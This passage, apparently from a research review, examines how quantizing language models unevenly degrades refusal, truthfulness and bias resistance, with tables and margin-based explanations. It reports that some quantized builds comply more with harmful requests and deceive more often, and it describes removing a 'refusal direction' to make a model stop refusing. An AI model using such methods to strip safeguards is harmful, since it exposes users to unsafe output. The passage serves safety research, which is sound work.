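Agnihotri and colleagues coined the term "jagged robustness" for damage that falls unevenly on a model's abilities and safeguards. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which they tested in an 8-bit version (INT8) and two 4-bit versions, one made with AWQ and one without it (INT4). The table gives the scores as percentages. The last column shows the change from the original model to INT4 divided by its standard error, assuming 300 items per test. Values below about 2 could easily be due to chance.

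| Test | Original | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 | INT4 change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 51.5 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 0.1 |
| BBQ accuracy | 42.0 | 43.7 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 0.7 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 | 1.4 |
| Deception rate (DeceptionBench) | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 | 2.7 |
| Following explicit instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 | 0.3 |
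| Success on ordinary user requests (WildChat) | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 | 2.1 |

Agnihotri and colleagues compared three builds with the original on ten tests. Only the last build's deception rate and its performance on ordinary requests changed by more than chance would usually explain. Even these changes could still be luck, since about one or two of 30 comparisons would pass the usual threshold by chance. The rise in deception is more convincing, because chance would produce a change that large less than once in 100 comparisons. Comparing individual answers before and after quantization would give a firmer result.

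DeceptionBench measures how often a model goes along with a request to deceive someone, which makes it closer to a refusal test than to TruthfulQA. A model can correctly identify a claim as false and still write it into a sales pitch when asked. The table therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model kept its knowledge of the truth but became more prone to lie. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that the deceptive requests are subtler than those in SORRY-Bench, many of them morally ambiguous, and that quantization damages subtle judgements first. This is plausible and fits Ferrara's examples of a build that kept refusing blunt requests but agreed to mildly objectionable ones. But the data don't establish it, because the rise in deception (11 points) and the rise in compliance (4 points) differ by only about 1.3 standard errors.

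The tests also differ in what the model has to do. For TruthfulQA and BBQ, the software compared the probabilities of fixed answers. For the other four, the model wrote a reply and a judge labelled it. Agnihotri and colleagues found uneven damage only in the written replies, with no good evidence of it among their multiple-choice tests, which also covered science, general knowledge and ethics. The apparent difference between truthfulness and refusal may therefore be partly due to the test format. BBQ scores also had little room to fall, since the original model's 42% was already close to the 33% expected from guessing.

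At INT4, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%, almost seven standard errors, while its TruthfulQA and BBQ scores changed no more than chance could explain. This difference may be misleading, because the INT4 build answered 42% of the same requests incoherently. When a user asked to be insulted, for example, it repeated itself about "insinuating" things until the text broke off. A judge that looks for refusals could count such a reply as compliance. Since incoherent replies rose by 39 points and compliance by only 21, incoherent replies could account for the entire increase in compliance. Scoring the coherent replies separately would show how much refusal the model lost.

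### Whether one method is consistently safest

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, looked for one quantization method that best preserved every behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With such a method, developers would have less need to test each behaviour separately. Besides AWQ and AQLM, they used QUIK, which keeps the most sensitive parts of each matrix at higher precision, and QuIP#, which spreads out unusually large weights and then stores groups of weights as codebook entries.

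To test refusal, they wrote OpenSafetyMini, a set of 1,067 prompts that a well-behaved model would often decline. A judge labelled each reply safe or unsafe. They also ran SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with a category on unfairness and bias. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to OpenSafetyMini and the accuracy in that category.

| Build | Bits in the label | Llama, safe replies | Llama, bias questions | Mistral, safe replies | Mistral, bias questions |
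|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 84.8 | 65.8 |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5 | 68.9 | 83.1 | 67.4 |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3 | 70.9 | 76.4 | 69.0 |
| QuIP# | 4 | 84.4 | 64.3 | 79.5 | 57.3 |
| QuIP# | 2 | 84.3 | 52.5 | 70.1 | 67.2 |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0 | 64.3 | 77.9 | 67.6 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral, where it lowered safety by 8 points, about five standard errors. AWQ was the safest 4-bit method for Mistral. At 2 bits, AQLM produced more safe replies than QuIP# in both models, and for Llama, 2-bit AQLM even did better than 4-bit QuIP#. An expanded version of the study, with 66 quantized variants, also found no consistently safest method, and methods that quantize during training did especially badly.

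Accuracy on the bias questions didn't track the share of safe replies. QUIK gave Mistral its lowest safety score at 4 bits but its highest accuracy on the bias questions. For Llama, going from 4 bits to 2 with QuIP# left the share of safe replies unchanged but lowered accuracy on the bias questions by 12 points. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a version of Llama altered to stop it refusing. Its share of safe replies dropped to 63%, while its accuracy on the bias questions stayed at 68.5%. A multiple-choice score on bias therefore doesn't predict whether a model will refuse. As with Qwen3, though, the format may explain part of the difference, because the safety test required written replies and the bias test only a choice.

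This study is also unusual in having people check the replies. Five raters with degrees in linguistics read answers from four versions of Llama. They rated 90.6% of the original's replies as safe and 78.8% of those from the 2-bit QuIP# build, a fall of 12 points, compared with 9 by the judge's ratings. They labelled 6% of that build's replies as errors, meaning the text was gibberish or repeated itself. Unsafe replies rose from 7% in the original to 13% in the 2-bit build. About half of the fall in safe replies therefore came from an increase in harmful answers, and most of the rest came from broken text.

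The AWQ results are relevant to the doubts about Kadadekar's baselines. In one study, AWQ lowered the share of safe replies by 3.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.7 points in Mistral-7B, though the second drop could be due to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues made two AWQ builds, and neither complied with significantly more harmful requests than its original. Kadadekar, by contrast, reports that AWQ lowered refusal by 16 points in another build of Mistral-7B and by 62 and 23 points in the two small Llama models. The prompts and most of the models differ, and smaller models may be more fragile. But if AWQ itself destroyed refusal, the other two studies would probably show at least some sign of it.

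## Why the three behaviours can move separately

Rounding changes almost every weight in a model, and the common quantization methods don't treat the weights behind refusal differently from those behind truthfulness. Even so, a quantized model can lose one behaviour and keep another. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but few have tested them on more than one behaviour, and most direct tests concern refusal.

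### Margins

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The margin is the difference between the chosen option's logit and that of the next best option. If only two options matter, a margin of 0.5 gives the leading option a probability of 62%, and a margin of 2 gives it 88%. Rounding the weights shifts the logits a little, and the model's choice changes if the shift favours the next best option by more than the margin.

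Suppose the shift follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The chance that a decision with margin $m$ flips is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a margin of 0.5 flips 16% of the time and a margin of 2 almost never does (about 3 times in 100,000). If heavier quantization doubles the standard deviation to 1.0, the chances rise to 31% and 2%. The same rounding can therefore change many close decisions and leave the clear ones alone.

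Ferrara uses this formula to explain why refusal and multiple-choice bias stayed flat in QuantiBias. In this account, the behaviours that alignment training reinforced directly have wide margins, while avoiding unprompted stereotypes in open-ended writing has a narrow one. With rounding to nearest, each extra bit roughly halves $\sigma$, so a behaviour with half the margin of another needs one more bit per weight to flip equally rarely. Ferrara concludes that no single precision is safe for every behaviour. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues with an earlier margin account of flips, from 2024.

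Under the margin account, the scores for two behaviours can also move separately when their margins are equal. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, each with a margin of 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. About 16 refusals flip, and the refusal rate falls to 84%. Suppose the model also answers 100 true-or-false questions, 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly, with the same margins. About 8 right answers become wrong and 8 wrong ones become right, so accuracy stays at 50%. Refusal then appears more fragile than truthfulness, even though the disturbance and the margins are identical.

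Real tests are less symmetrical than this, but many refusal rates start above 90%, while TruthfulQA scores often start near the middle of their range. Some of the difference between the two behaviours may come from these different starting points alone. Counting the responses that flip in each direction would show whether it does.

### How well the formula fits

The best test of the formula comes from reward models, which score replies so that a developer can select or train on the better ones. A reward model's margin is the difference between two scores, so it is easy to measure. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compared the decisions of eight reward models before and after 4-bit quantization. They estimated $\sigma$ from half of the comparisons and used it to predict how often decisions would flip in the other half.

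Between 1% and 12% of the decisions flipped, depending on the model and method. In each of the 30 combinations tested, at least 89% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30, usually 20 to 45% more than actually occurred. So it ranks decisions well but only roughly predicts how many will change.

Larger models were more stable because fewer of their decisions were close relative to the noise. In the Qwen3-based reward models, $\sigma$ fell from 34% of the spread of the margins at 0.6 billion weights to 10% at 8 billion, and the share of decisions with margins below twice $\sigma$ fell from 25% to 7%.

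The formula did worse when Shewale and colleagues asked three chat models to pick the better of two replies, a task much closer to BBQ or a refusal. It predicted too few flips in two of the six combinations. For one build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 24% of decisions would flip, but 38% did, partly because decisions with margins of three to five times $\sigma$ flipped, which normally distributed noise would almost never cause. Since the studies of truthfulness, bias and refusal all use chat models, this failure matters more for them than the good fit on reward models.

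*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tested two models that fill in many tokens at once, and their close decisions behaved as expected. With weights and activations at 4 bits, 47% of one model's choices with margins below 0.1 flipped, as did 51% of the other's, which is about the rate a coin toss would produce.

An earlier result points the same way, though it is easy to read too much into it. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) tested 4-bit GPTQ versions of BLOOM, OPT, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B on six sets of common-sense questions. Confidence in the true answer fell (on HellaSwag, by 1 point for BLOOM and 3 for LLaMA) and changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure.

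Some of that pattern follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. If rounding adds 0.5 to every margin, a probability of 50% rises to 62%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.4%. Proskurina and colleagues therefore showed only that the same disturbance has more visible effects on uncertain questions, not that rounding disturbs those questions more. Hua and colleagues later found that uncertain answers to bias questions also flip most, and *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) uses the same premise to examine whether disagreement between two quantized copies reveals a wrong answer.

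### Shrinking margins

Quantization may do more than add random noise. In *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied sixteen models. According to Kaya, they found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear, meaning each margin falls by about the same proportion.

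Shrinkage can't flip a decision on its own, because a margin reduced by a quarter still favours the same answer, but it makes other disturbances more likely to flip it. If a margin of 2 shrinks to 1.5 and $\sigma$ is 1.0, the chance of a flip rises from 2% to 7%. If the margin for refusals shrank by a quarter while the margin for "unknown" answers on BBQ shrank by half, the two behaviours would flip at different rates even if their margins had started equal.

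*HiFA4* (2026) rounded the numbers in a model's attention calculations, not its weights, to 4 bits. On TruthfulQA, margins narrowed even on questions that the model still answered correctly, so the accuracy score doesn't show this kind of damage. Shewale and colleagues also found that margins narrowed in some reward models, but accounting for this didn't help them predict which decisions would flip.

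In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, Razan and Shivam (2026) studied refusal using the margins at the first token of the reply, and compared real 4-bit rounding error with random noise in the weights. Kaya reports that the refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that flipped, as the margin account predicts, but that the noise model predicted too few flips, as it did for some of Shewale and colleagues' chat models. Shrinking margins could explain the shortfall, and so could errors that push many refusals in the same direction.

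Nobody has yet tested the claim most relevant here, that refusal has wider margins than open-ended bias resistance. Ferrara infers the widths from how developers train models and from which behaviours changed little under quantization, and says the data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The only direct comparison with measured rates uses three points, Qwen3-8B's rates of stereotyped answers at 5.24, 2.79 and 1.13 bits. In the theory, the increase in stereotyped answers quadruples with each bit removed at high precision. If that held down to 1.13 bits, going from 2.79 to 1.13 bits would raise the rate about ten times as much as going from 5.24 to 2.79. The measured ratio was about 2.3, but the first increase is so uncertain that a ratio of ten can't be ruled out.

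A proper test would measure the margins of all three behaviours in one full-precision model, then count how many decisions flip in its quantized versions. If refusals and stereotype decisions with the same margin flipped at clearly different rates, differences in margin alone couldn't explain why the behaviours move separately.

### A 27B model and a 1B model

Any general explanation has to account for two results that seem to conflict. Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of harmful requests at every precision down to 1.13 bits per weight. In Kadadekar's study, which measured refusal by string matching, Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 62 points with 4-bit AWQ and 68 with GPTQ.

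Margins can explain the first result, if they are wide enough. Under the rule that each bit halves $\sigma$, going from 5.24 bits to 2.79 would make the noise about 5.5 times as large. To flip less than 2% of the time at 2.79 bits, a refusal needs a margin of at least twice the noise there, or 11 times the noise at 5.24 bits. That is a lot, but blunt harmful requests are easy cases for a large, recent model, and Shewale and colleagues' results suggest that the noise shrinks relative to the margins as models grow. (Their largest reward model had 8 billion weights, so this is an extrapolation.)

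The same model's over-refusal rate is harder to explain. The model refused 33% of harmless requests at full precision and 34% at 1.13 bits. Many of those decisions should be close calls, because the requests in XSTest resemble harmful ones. Either the margins were wide here too, or some refusals became answers while about as many answers became refusals. Ferrara reports only the rates, so we can't tell which.

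The collapse in the 1B model doesn't fit the simple formula. Noise with no preferred direction can't flip a decision more than half the time, however large it is. Llama-3.2-1B refused 93.6% of the requests before quantization, so it should still refuse at least 47% after it. The measured rates were 32% with AWQ and 26% with GPTQ. According to the judge, refusal fell from 100% to 63% and 56%. Those rates are within the limit, but the formula produces them only if the noise was roughly three to seven times the typical margin. The model's Q4_K_M build stores only slightly more bits per weight, so noise that large should have flipped refusals there too, but its refusal rate moved by less than 3 points by the judge's count.

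So something probably pushed most of the refusals in one direction. It could have been the rounding error in those two builds, or the change of software between them and their baseline. The margin account explains well why refusal held in the 27B model, but it explains the 1B result only if there was also such a push.

A push can do the most damage when the margins are all similar. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) argues this for models in which a single layer determines refusal. If 100 refusals have margins between 0.8 and 1.2, a push of 0.7 removes none of them and a push of 1.3 removes them all. If the margins are spread evenly from 0 to 5, the same pushes remove about 14 and 26. The argument concerns the KV cache, the model's stored record of earlier tokens, which some systems also round to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*,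 found such sudden losses when they rounded this cache. Mistral-7B lost 15% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. They found that the losses depended on whether the channels that carry refusal also have unusually large activations, which quantizers handle badly. Nobody has shown that this happens when only the weights are rounded.

Thinking in terms of margins may no longer make sense at very low precision. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which quantized models fail, and argues that compensating for errors can't repair the second, in which the computation itself breaks down. A quantized model that writes gibberish isn't choosing narrowly between a stereotype and a neutral answer, so its bias score is little evidence about margins.

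### Where truth and refusal sit inside the model

Another explanation is that the behaviours depend on different internal structures, some of which survive rounding better. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave researchers a simple way to study this for refusal. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, then replacing each activation $x$ with

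$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

removes the component along it, and the model largely stops refusing. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Other researchers have since used the method to compare models before and after post-training and before and after quantization.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. They derived a truthfulness direction from true and false statements. This direction was very similar before and after post-training, and the pretrained model's direction could still steer the post-trained model. The refusal direction differed between the two versions, and the pretrained model's had only a limited effect on the post-trained model. Post-training hardly changed where the models stored facts. For Llama,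 maps of these locations before and after post-training had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

These findings support the view that factual knowledge and a sense of what is true come mostly from pretraining, while refusal comes mostly from post-training. They don't show that refusal is more fragile under quantization, because Du and colleagues didn't quantize anything, and we can't infer how rounding affects a structure from when it formed. Post-training could equally have made refusal robust, as Ferrara supposes. The truthfulness direction also separates true statements from false ones like "The city of Seattle is in France", which is a different task from resisting a popular myth in a written answer.

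The refusal direction itself survives quantization well. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) made 8-bit and AWQ builds of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A single direction still controlled refusal in all four builds, and the best layer and token position for reading it were the same as in the original models. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, usually changed the best place to read it. Kaya reports a similarity above 0.99 between the quantized and original directions in their study, where 1 means identical.

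Kadadekar found nearly the same thing in builds whose measured refusal rates had collapsed. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every AWQ and GPTQ build, which corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees at most, and it didn't distinguish the builds with large refusal losses from the others. Neurons associated with safety took on 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this too was true of the harmless builds as well as the worrying ones. (Since the change of software may have caused much of the measured loss, some of the "worrying" builds may not have been damaged in the first place, and it would then be no surprise that their internals look normal.)

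A stable refusal direction doesn't guarantee stable behaviour, because the similarity measures only which way the direction points. A harmful request could produce a weaker signal along it, or later layers could respond to the signal differently. Kaya checked the first possibility by measuring how far each build's activations lay along the original refusal direction. In a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B that had become more compliant, the activations had moved away from refusal by 0.80, as expected. But in a build with random noise, they moved by 0.66 without any increase in compliance. In the 4-bit build, they moved further, by 1.42, on a different test where its behaviour didn't change. Across 15 builds, the correlation between movement and compliance was too weak to distinguish from chance.

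Similarly, Fu and colleagues' probes could still separate true statements from false ones at 4 bits. The evidence so far therefore doesn't suggest that quantization erases one representation and spares the other. None of these studies looked for a direction for stereotypes, so the comparison doesn't yet cover bias. The location account would gain support if, in the same build, rounding weakened the signal for one behaviour much more than for another and the behaviour changed accordingly.

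### First words and long answers

Refusal and stereotyping also differ in where they arise in a reply. Kaya cites Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) for the finding that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens. A reply that begins "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, whereas an open-ended answer about two groups of colleagues can introduce a stereotype in any sentence.

An answer with more places where a stereotype could appear is more likely to contain one, even if every decision has the same margin. Suppose an answer has 20 such places, each with a 1% chance of a stereotype. If the chances are independent, 18% of answers will contain at least one. If rounding raises each chance to 1.5%, the share rises to 26%. With only one such place per answer, the share would rise from 1% to 1.5%, a change that few benchmarks could detect.

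This could explain why Ferrara found so many stereotypes in open-ended answers and so few on BBQ. If so, the gap should appear at every precision, including full precision. A build's extra stereotypes should also be spread through the answer, and most of the increase should disappear if the judge is given only the first sentence. Ferrara's released replies could be used to test this. In the five smaller models that Ferrara screened, the stereotype rate hardly rose as precision fell from 8 bits to 2, so either the chance of a stereotype per sentence didn't change much or the judge missed the change.

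Kaya's experiments on refusal partly support the idea that the opening of a reply matters. Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original when it wrote the whole reply itself, but the difference disappeared when the opening was fixed. Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build, however, became more compliant only when continuing replies that had already begun to comply. Some of what keeps a model from giving harmful help must therefore come after the first few words, and quantization can change that part too.

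Measurements of the first token don't identify the builds that lost the most refusal, either. Kadadekar compared each build's uncertainty about its first token with the original model's, and the change was no larger in the builds with serious losses. Builds with lower refusal rates did use a wider variety of first words (a correlation of −0.78 across 45 builds). But the refusal rates came from string matching, so part of that correlation may come from the scoring method.

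### Whether the size or the pattern of the error matters

None of these explanations establishes whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Kaya tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, mainly using 4-bit builds made by rounding to nearest at 4.5 bits per weight. As the null, Kaya used an 8-bit build of each model, which rounding should hardly affect, to measure how much the results vary when nothing important has changed.

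The null was necessary because a few labels or decisions normally change in an 8-bit build. Rerunning the same full-precision weights produced identical text, but the 8-bit builds gave different replies to most prompts in two of the three models and to about two thirds in the third. The judge's label changed for 3 to 10% of the prompts, even though the overall rate of harmful replies didn't change significantly. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar result for a 27B decision-making model. Restarting the program changed none of the model's decisions, while an 8-bit build changed about 1%.

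At 4 bits, two of Kaya's three models changed, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Human labels showed a larger but much less certain increase of 19 points. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

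Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with others of the same size. Some builds shuffled the real errors within each group of 64 weights, and others used random Gaussian noise. The "mirror" build reversed every error, so a weight rounded up by 0.02 went down by 0.02 instead. Further builds halved or doubled the real error. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted.

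| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding to nearest | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six random errors of the same size, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | Broken build | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Reversing the rounding error reversed the estimated effect in both models. Neither reversed effect is significant by itself, but both differ clearly from the effect in the real build. Scaling the error changed the effect almost in proportion. Half of Llama's rounding error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed how well the build predicted ordinary replies, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the drop.

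This is strong evidence that the size of the error doesn't determine the direction of the change. Kaya also attributes each shift to the specific rounding error. A different error would have had a different effect, but that doesn't show that rounding errors behave differently from random ones. In Llama, the six random errors changed compliance by −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real error's −10.3 is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could be a rather extreme draw from the same distribution. Kaya's confidence interval for the difference is much narrower because it reflects only the choice of prompts, not the choice of random errors.

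Something other than luck may also have been involved in Llama. The three shuffled errors lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, almost half of the real error's effect, while the three Gaussian ones raised it by 2.5. Shuffling keeps the real error values and rearranges them within a group, so part of the effect may come from the values themselves. Three builds of each kind are too few to be sure.

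The results supply what the simple margin formula lacks. Ferrara treats the shift in a margin as having a mean of about zero, which fits the average over many possible errors. But each user has one build with one fixed error, and that error can push thousands of decisions the same way. If $\mu$ is the build's average push on a behaviour, the chance of a flip becomes

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m + \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

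With a margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a push of −0.5 raises the chance of a flip from 16% to 50%, and a push of +0.5 lowers it to 2%. The push on refusal can differ from the push on truthfulness or bias resistance, so the three behaviours could change differently even if their margins were identical. Different pushes would also explain why the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B in Kadadekar's study refused equally often but differed so much in bias.

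In Kaya's study, Llama's compliance fell from 45%, which fits this version better than the simple one. Noise without a preferred direction tends to move a rate towards 50%, because it flips more decisions on the larger side.

However, Kaya measured only refusal and compliance, in three small models. Nobody has tested builds with shuffled, mirrored or scaled errors on TruthfulQA, BBQ or an open-ended stereotype test, so the claim that each build shifts truthfulness and bias in its own direction is a reasonable guess. Testing it would be fairly easy, since the altered builds are simple to make and both multiple-choice tests run quickly. If a build became more biased but its mirrored version did not become less biased, or if random errors consistently increased bias, bias would not work the way refusal does in Kaya's data.

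Quantization methods may have more in common than Kaya's results suggest. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The methods mostly had trouble with the same passages of web text, with an average correlation of 0.82. This doesn't contradict Kaya, because every method could disturb the same inputs most while the direction of the resulting change in behaviour differs from build to build.

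### Calibration data

In the last explanation, the cause is the text that quantization methods use to decide what to preserve. Ferrara argues that this text is mostly code and chat, that it "carries no bias signal", and that quantizers therefore leave the weights that prevent bias unprotected.

The argument has a mathematical form. Suppose a quantizer can choose the precision of every weight separately, and gives weight $j$ an error variance of $\theta/H_j$. Here $H_j$ measures how much the model's loss on the calibration text depends on that weight, and $\theta$ depends on the total number of bits available. If $s_j$ measures how much the same weight affects the margin of some behaviour, the variance of the shift in that margin is

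$$\sigma^2 = \theta \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{H_j} \ \geq\ \frac{\theta\,\lVert s\rVert^2}{C},$$

where $C$ is the behaviour's "coverage", an average of the $H_j$ that gives more weight to the parameters that matter for the behaviour. If the calibration text exercises those parameters half as much, the minimum variance doubles.

The inequality is sound, but it describes an idealized quantizer. AWQ and GPTQ normally store every weight in a layer at the same precision, and the GGUF presets vary it only by whole matrices. The inequality also matters only if bias resistance has low coverage, which Ferrara didn't measure. The evidence is that perplexity and coding held up while open-ended bias got worse. Inferring low coverage from that decline is nearly circular, because low coverage is supposed to explain the decline. The decline isn't established either, since nobody ran the main open-ended test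 at full precision.

Methods that use no calibration text provide a better check. Rath and Maliakkal found large increases in stereotyped answers at 3 bits with plain rounding to nearest, so the problem can occur without calibration text. In Hua and colleagues' study, average bias scores changed at similar rates under all four 4-bit methods, including plain rounding. If calibration diverted protection away from bias, the calibrated methods should have done noticeably worse. The results for refusal are mixed. In Kaya's study, AWQ reproduced the shift that plain rounding caused in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B.

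Ordinary text also probably carries some signal. GPTQ builds often calibrate on random web pages, as Proskurina and colleagues' did, and web pages are full of sentences about men and women, nationalities and religions. Such text will exercise many of the weights that a model uses to write about social groups. It may not exercise the weights that make a model withhold a stereotype, so it would be easier to defend the claim that ordinary text carries little signal than the claim that it carries none.

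The choice of calibration text can affect safety, at least in pruning. Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights of two Llama models. To choose which weights to keep, they used either harmful requests and refusals or general instructions with anything related to safety removed. The table gives the success rate of one type of jailbreak on 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Pruned, safety text | Pruned, general text |
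|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Each difference between the two kinds of text is about two standard errors, so the effect is probably real. But deleting half the weights is much harsher than 4-bit rounding, and the experiment covered only refusal. The equivalent test for quantization would hold the model, method and precision fixed, change the calibration text, and measure all three behaviours. It would need several random samples of each kind of text, because Kaya's results suggest that two builds can differ by several points just because they contain different errors.

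## Whether protecting one behaviour protects the others

Methods for repairing quantized models can also test whether refusal, truthfulness and bias resistance depend on the same weights. If they do, protecting the weights behind refusal should also protect truthfulness and bias resistance. If they depend on different weights, those two should do no better than under ordinary quantization.

Lowering the rounding error everywhere helps every behaviour, whether or not the behaviours share weights, so a fair comparison needs a quantized model that uses the same amount of storage to protect randomly chosen weights. Some methods also push a model past its original behaviour, so they edit the model as much as they repair it. None of the four methods below comes with TruthfulQA results, so the nearest substitutes for truthfulness are knowledge tests such as MMLU.

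### Keeping the sensitive weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, kept some weights of a 4-bit AWQ build at 16 bits, choosing those that mattered most for fairness and safety. They measured a weight's importance by the squared gradient of a loss, which estimates how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in that weight. Their fairness loss is the gap between how well the model predicts a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped ending to the same StereoSet sentence. Their safety loss measures how well it predicts text from AdvBench. They then subtracted the weight's importance for ordinary text:

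$$\text{FairScore} = I_{\text{fair}} - \beta I_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \text{SafeScore} = I_{\text{safe}} - \beta I_{\text{gen}}.$$

Each $I$ is a squared gradient averaged over 128 examples, and $\beta$ was 1 in the main tests. The subtraction lowers the rank of weights that matter for everything. Squaring removes the sign, so a weight that strengthens a stereotype can score as high as one that weakens it. The method therefore preserves the original model's preferences, whether or not they are fair.

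Al Hakim and colleagues added the fairness and safety scores and kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits. They don't report how much the fairness and safety weights overlap. The overlap between the top 60% for each would mean little, because two sets of that size must share at least 20% of all the weights, and two unrelated sets would share about 36%. The overlap between the top 1% for each would be much more informative.

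Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits also takes a lot of memory. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the scales or a record of which weights stay at 16 bits. An 8-bit build is smaller, and the 8-bit builds in the same study mostly behaved like the originals. Keeping 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits, but Llama-3.1-8B then scored 73.8% on SafetyBench, below the plain AWQ build's 75.9%.

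### Results before and after protection

Before trying the repair, Al Hakim and colleagues compared five quantization methods on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded that dynamic quantization, which sets the scales for activations while the model runs, is more stable than static quantization, which fixes them in advance. But precision probably explains most of the difference, because both dynamic methods use 8 bits, while two of the three static ones, GPTQ and AWQ, use 4. The third, SmoothQuant, uses 8 bits and was almost as stable as the dynamic methods on Llama and Qwen.

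They measured bias in English, French, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, and responses to harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. Safety declined more outside English. With GPTQ, Qwen's share of safe replies stayed at 87% in English but fell by 7 percentage points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. About half of the Korean drop and two thirds of the Arabic drop came from irrelevant or nonsensical replies, and the rest came from harmful answers.

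The next table shows the effect of protecting 60% of the weights. The ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50. The HEx-PHI column gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last three columns give the percentage of safe replies to MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests.

| Model | Build | CrowS-Pairs, English | HEx-PHI | MultiJail, English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
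| Gemma-7B | Original | 60.9 | 9.3 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| | AWQ | 62.6 | 8.7 | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| | AWQ, protected | 61.6 | 9.3 | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 65.1 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | AWQ | 64.3 | 9.0 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| | AWQ, protected | 64.6 | 7.3 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 62.0 | 12.7 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| | AWQ | 61.9 | 14.0 | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
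| | AWQ, protected | 60.3 | 10.0 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 |

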